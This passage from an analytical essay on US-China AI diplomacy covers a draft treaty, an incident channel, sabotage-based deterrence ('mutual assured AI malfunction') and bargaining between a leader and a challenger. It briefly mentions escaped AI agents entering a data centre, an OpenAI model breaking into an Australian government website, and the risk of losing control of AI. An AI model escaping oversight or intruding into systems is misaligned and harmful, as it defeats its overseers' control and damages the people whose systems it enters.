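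The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests suggests a more modest way to start. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably a duty to declare very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would then know where to go if the two powers later agreed to admit them, though the declarations wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing.

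The draft proposes starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel would fit that stage. The Trump administration doesn't see the channel as a first step towards anything larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a great power would not let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, and would sabotage the project first, with spies or cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Because each side expects this, neither should make an all-out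 attempt to build one. They call the situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening to attack it has an advantage over a treaty, because neither side has to sign anything or trust the other. But it depends on each side seeing what the other is doing and being able to stop it. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded and 20 from retaliation if it attacked, and an attack has a 50% chance of working. Attacking is then worthwhile once the country thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the rival is about to succeed. The country could therefore attack even when the rival probably isn't about to succeed. If an attack has only a 20% chance of working, it is never worthwhile, so the threat doesn't deter the rival.

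Critics doubt both parts. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless, though they concede that a state might risk nuclear war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical in "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work" (2025). David Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, thinks the idea would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

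Sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. If each country knows the other prepares secret cyberattacks on its AI projects, it will find it much harder to believe a call saying that escaped agents got into a data centre by accident.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may start a war, or people may lose control of the AI. Threatening sabotage is meant to keep a rival from winning, but it may make war more likely. It reduces the risk of losing control only if it makes both sides slow down.

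They argue that China does not yet seem to be racing, and that American technology companies have promoted the idea that it is. Their evidence is mostly what China does in public, so a secret programme could prove them wrong. They also took American sales of H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington was not fully racing either. The November chip rule and Trump's remark the day after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins" both weaken that argument a little.

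One argument is that joint safety research might succeed where other kinds of cooperation fail, because whichever country built advanced AI first would then know more about controlling it. This is plausible, though in Stafford and colleagues' model a partial improvement in safety can backfire.

### Should the leader deal early or late?

Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in an AFP report in The Straits Times. But Trump also told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Both may be right, since a country with a comfortable lead risks less by talking but has less reason to accept limits.

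Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a country, coming second is worth 2, and racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A reliable agreement would remove that risk and leave the two countries 12 to divide.

| Leader's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the challenger | Would both accept 6 each? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 4.8 | Yes |
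| 70% | 6.1 | 3.5 | No, the leader would refuse |
| 90% | 7.4 | 2.2 | No, the leader would refuse |

Even when one power has a big lead, both can prefer some bargain to racing. At 90%, for example, both would gain if the leader got 8 and the challenger 4. It is harder to find a real agreement with such an unequal split. The draft's training limit is the same for everyone, so it suits an even race better. Freezing each country's computing power at its current level would suit a leader, but China would have to accept permanent second place. The Soviet Union refused something similar in the Baruch Plan.

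The leader's expectations matter as much as the size of its lead. If it thinks the lead will shrink, it should settle early, while it can still get good terms, but it can wait if it thinks the lead will grow. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in chips, which gives Washington a reason to wait, though the smaller gap between Chinese and American models is a reason to settle early.

Nuclear history gives some support to the view that limits on the main weapons come late. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union when the two agreed to set up a hotline in 1963. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. Waiting was dangerous then, and it could be more dangerous with AI if one side can gain a decisive advantage within months.

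### What the rest of the world would get

If the two powers avoid a war or a catastrophic accident, every other country benefits without contributing. But a bargain between the two could leave the rest worse off in other ways. The incident channel is bilateral, so Australia is not entitled to an alert through it, even though an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. Countries that host data centres bear part of the burden of the chip rule, because they may lose Chinese customers without having had a say in it.

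On 20 November Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. He has published no rule, and a ban would contradict his programme for exporting complete AI systems. If he imposed one, allies would lose one of their main ways of getting computing power in their own countries.

The draft agreement would go furthest. Europe's EUROPA model would very probably exceed its training limit, and the agreement would rule out a coalition project on the scale Leicht describes. Countries that refused to join would still face the chip restrictions.

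But the two powers could not make such a limit last on their own. The draft estimates that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. Tracking chips would also require help from states that control chokepoints in chipmaking, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. The draft allows such states to join the council. They would do best to ask for seats and copies of any incident alerts before they agree to help track chips.
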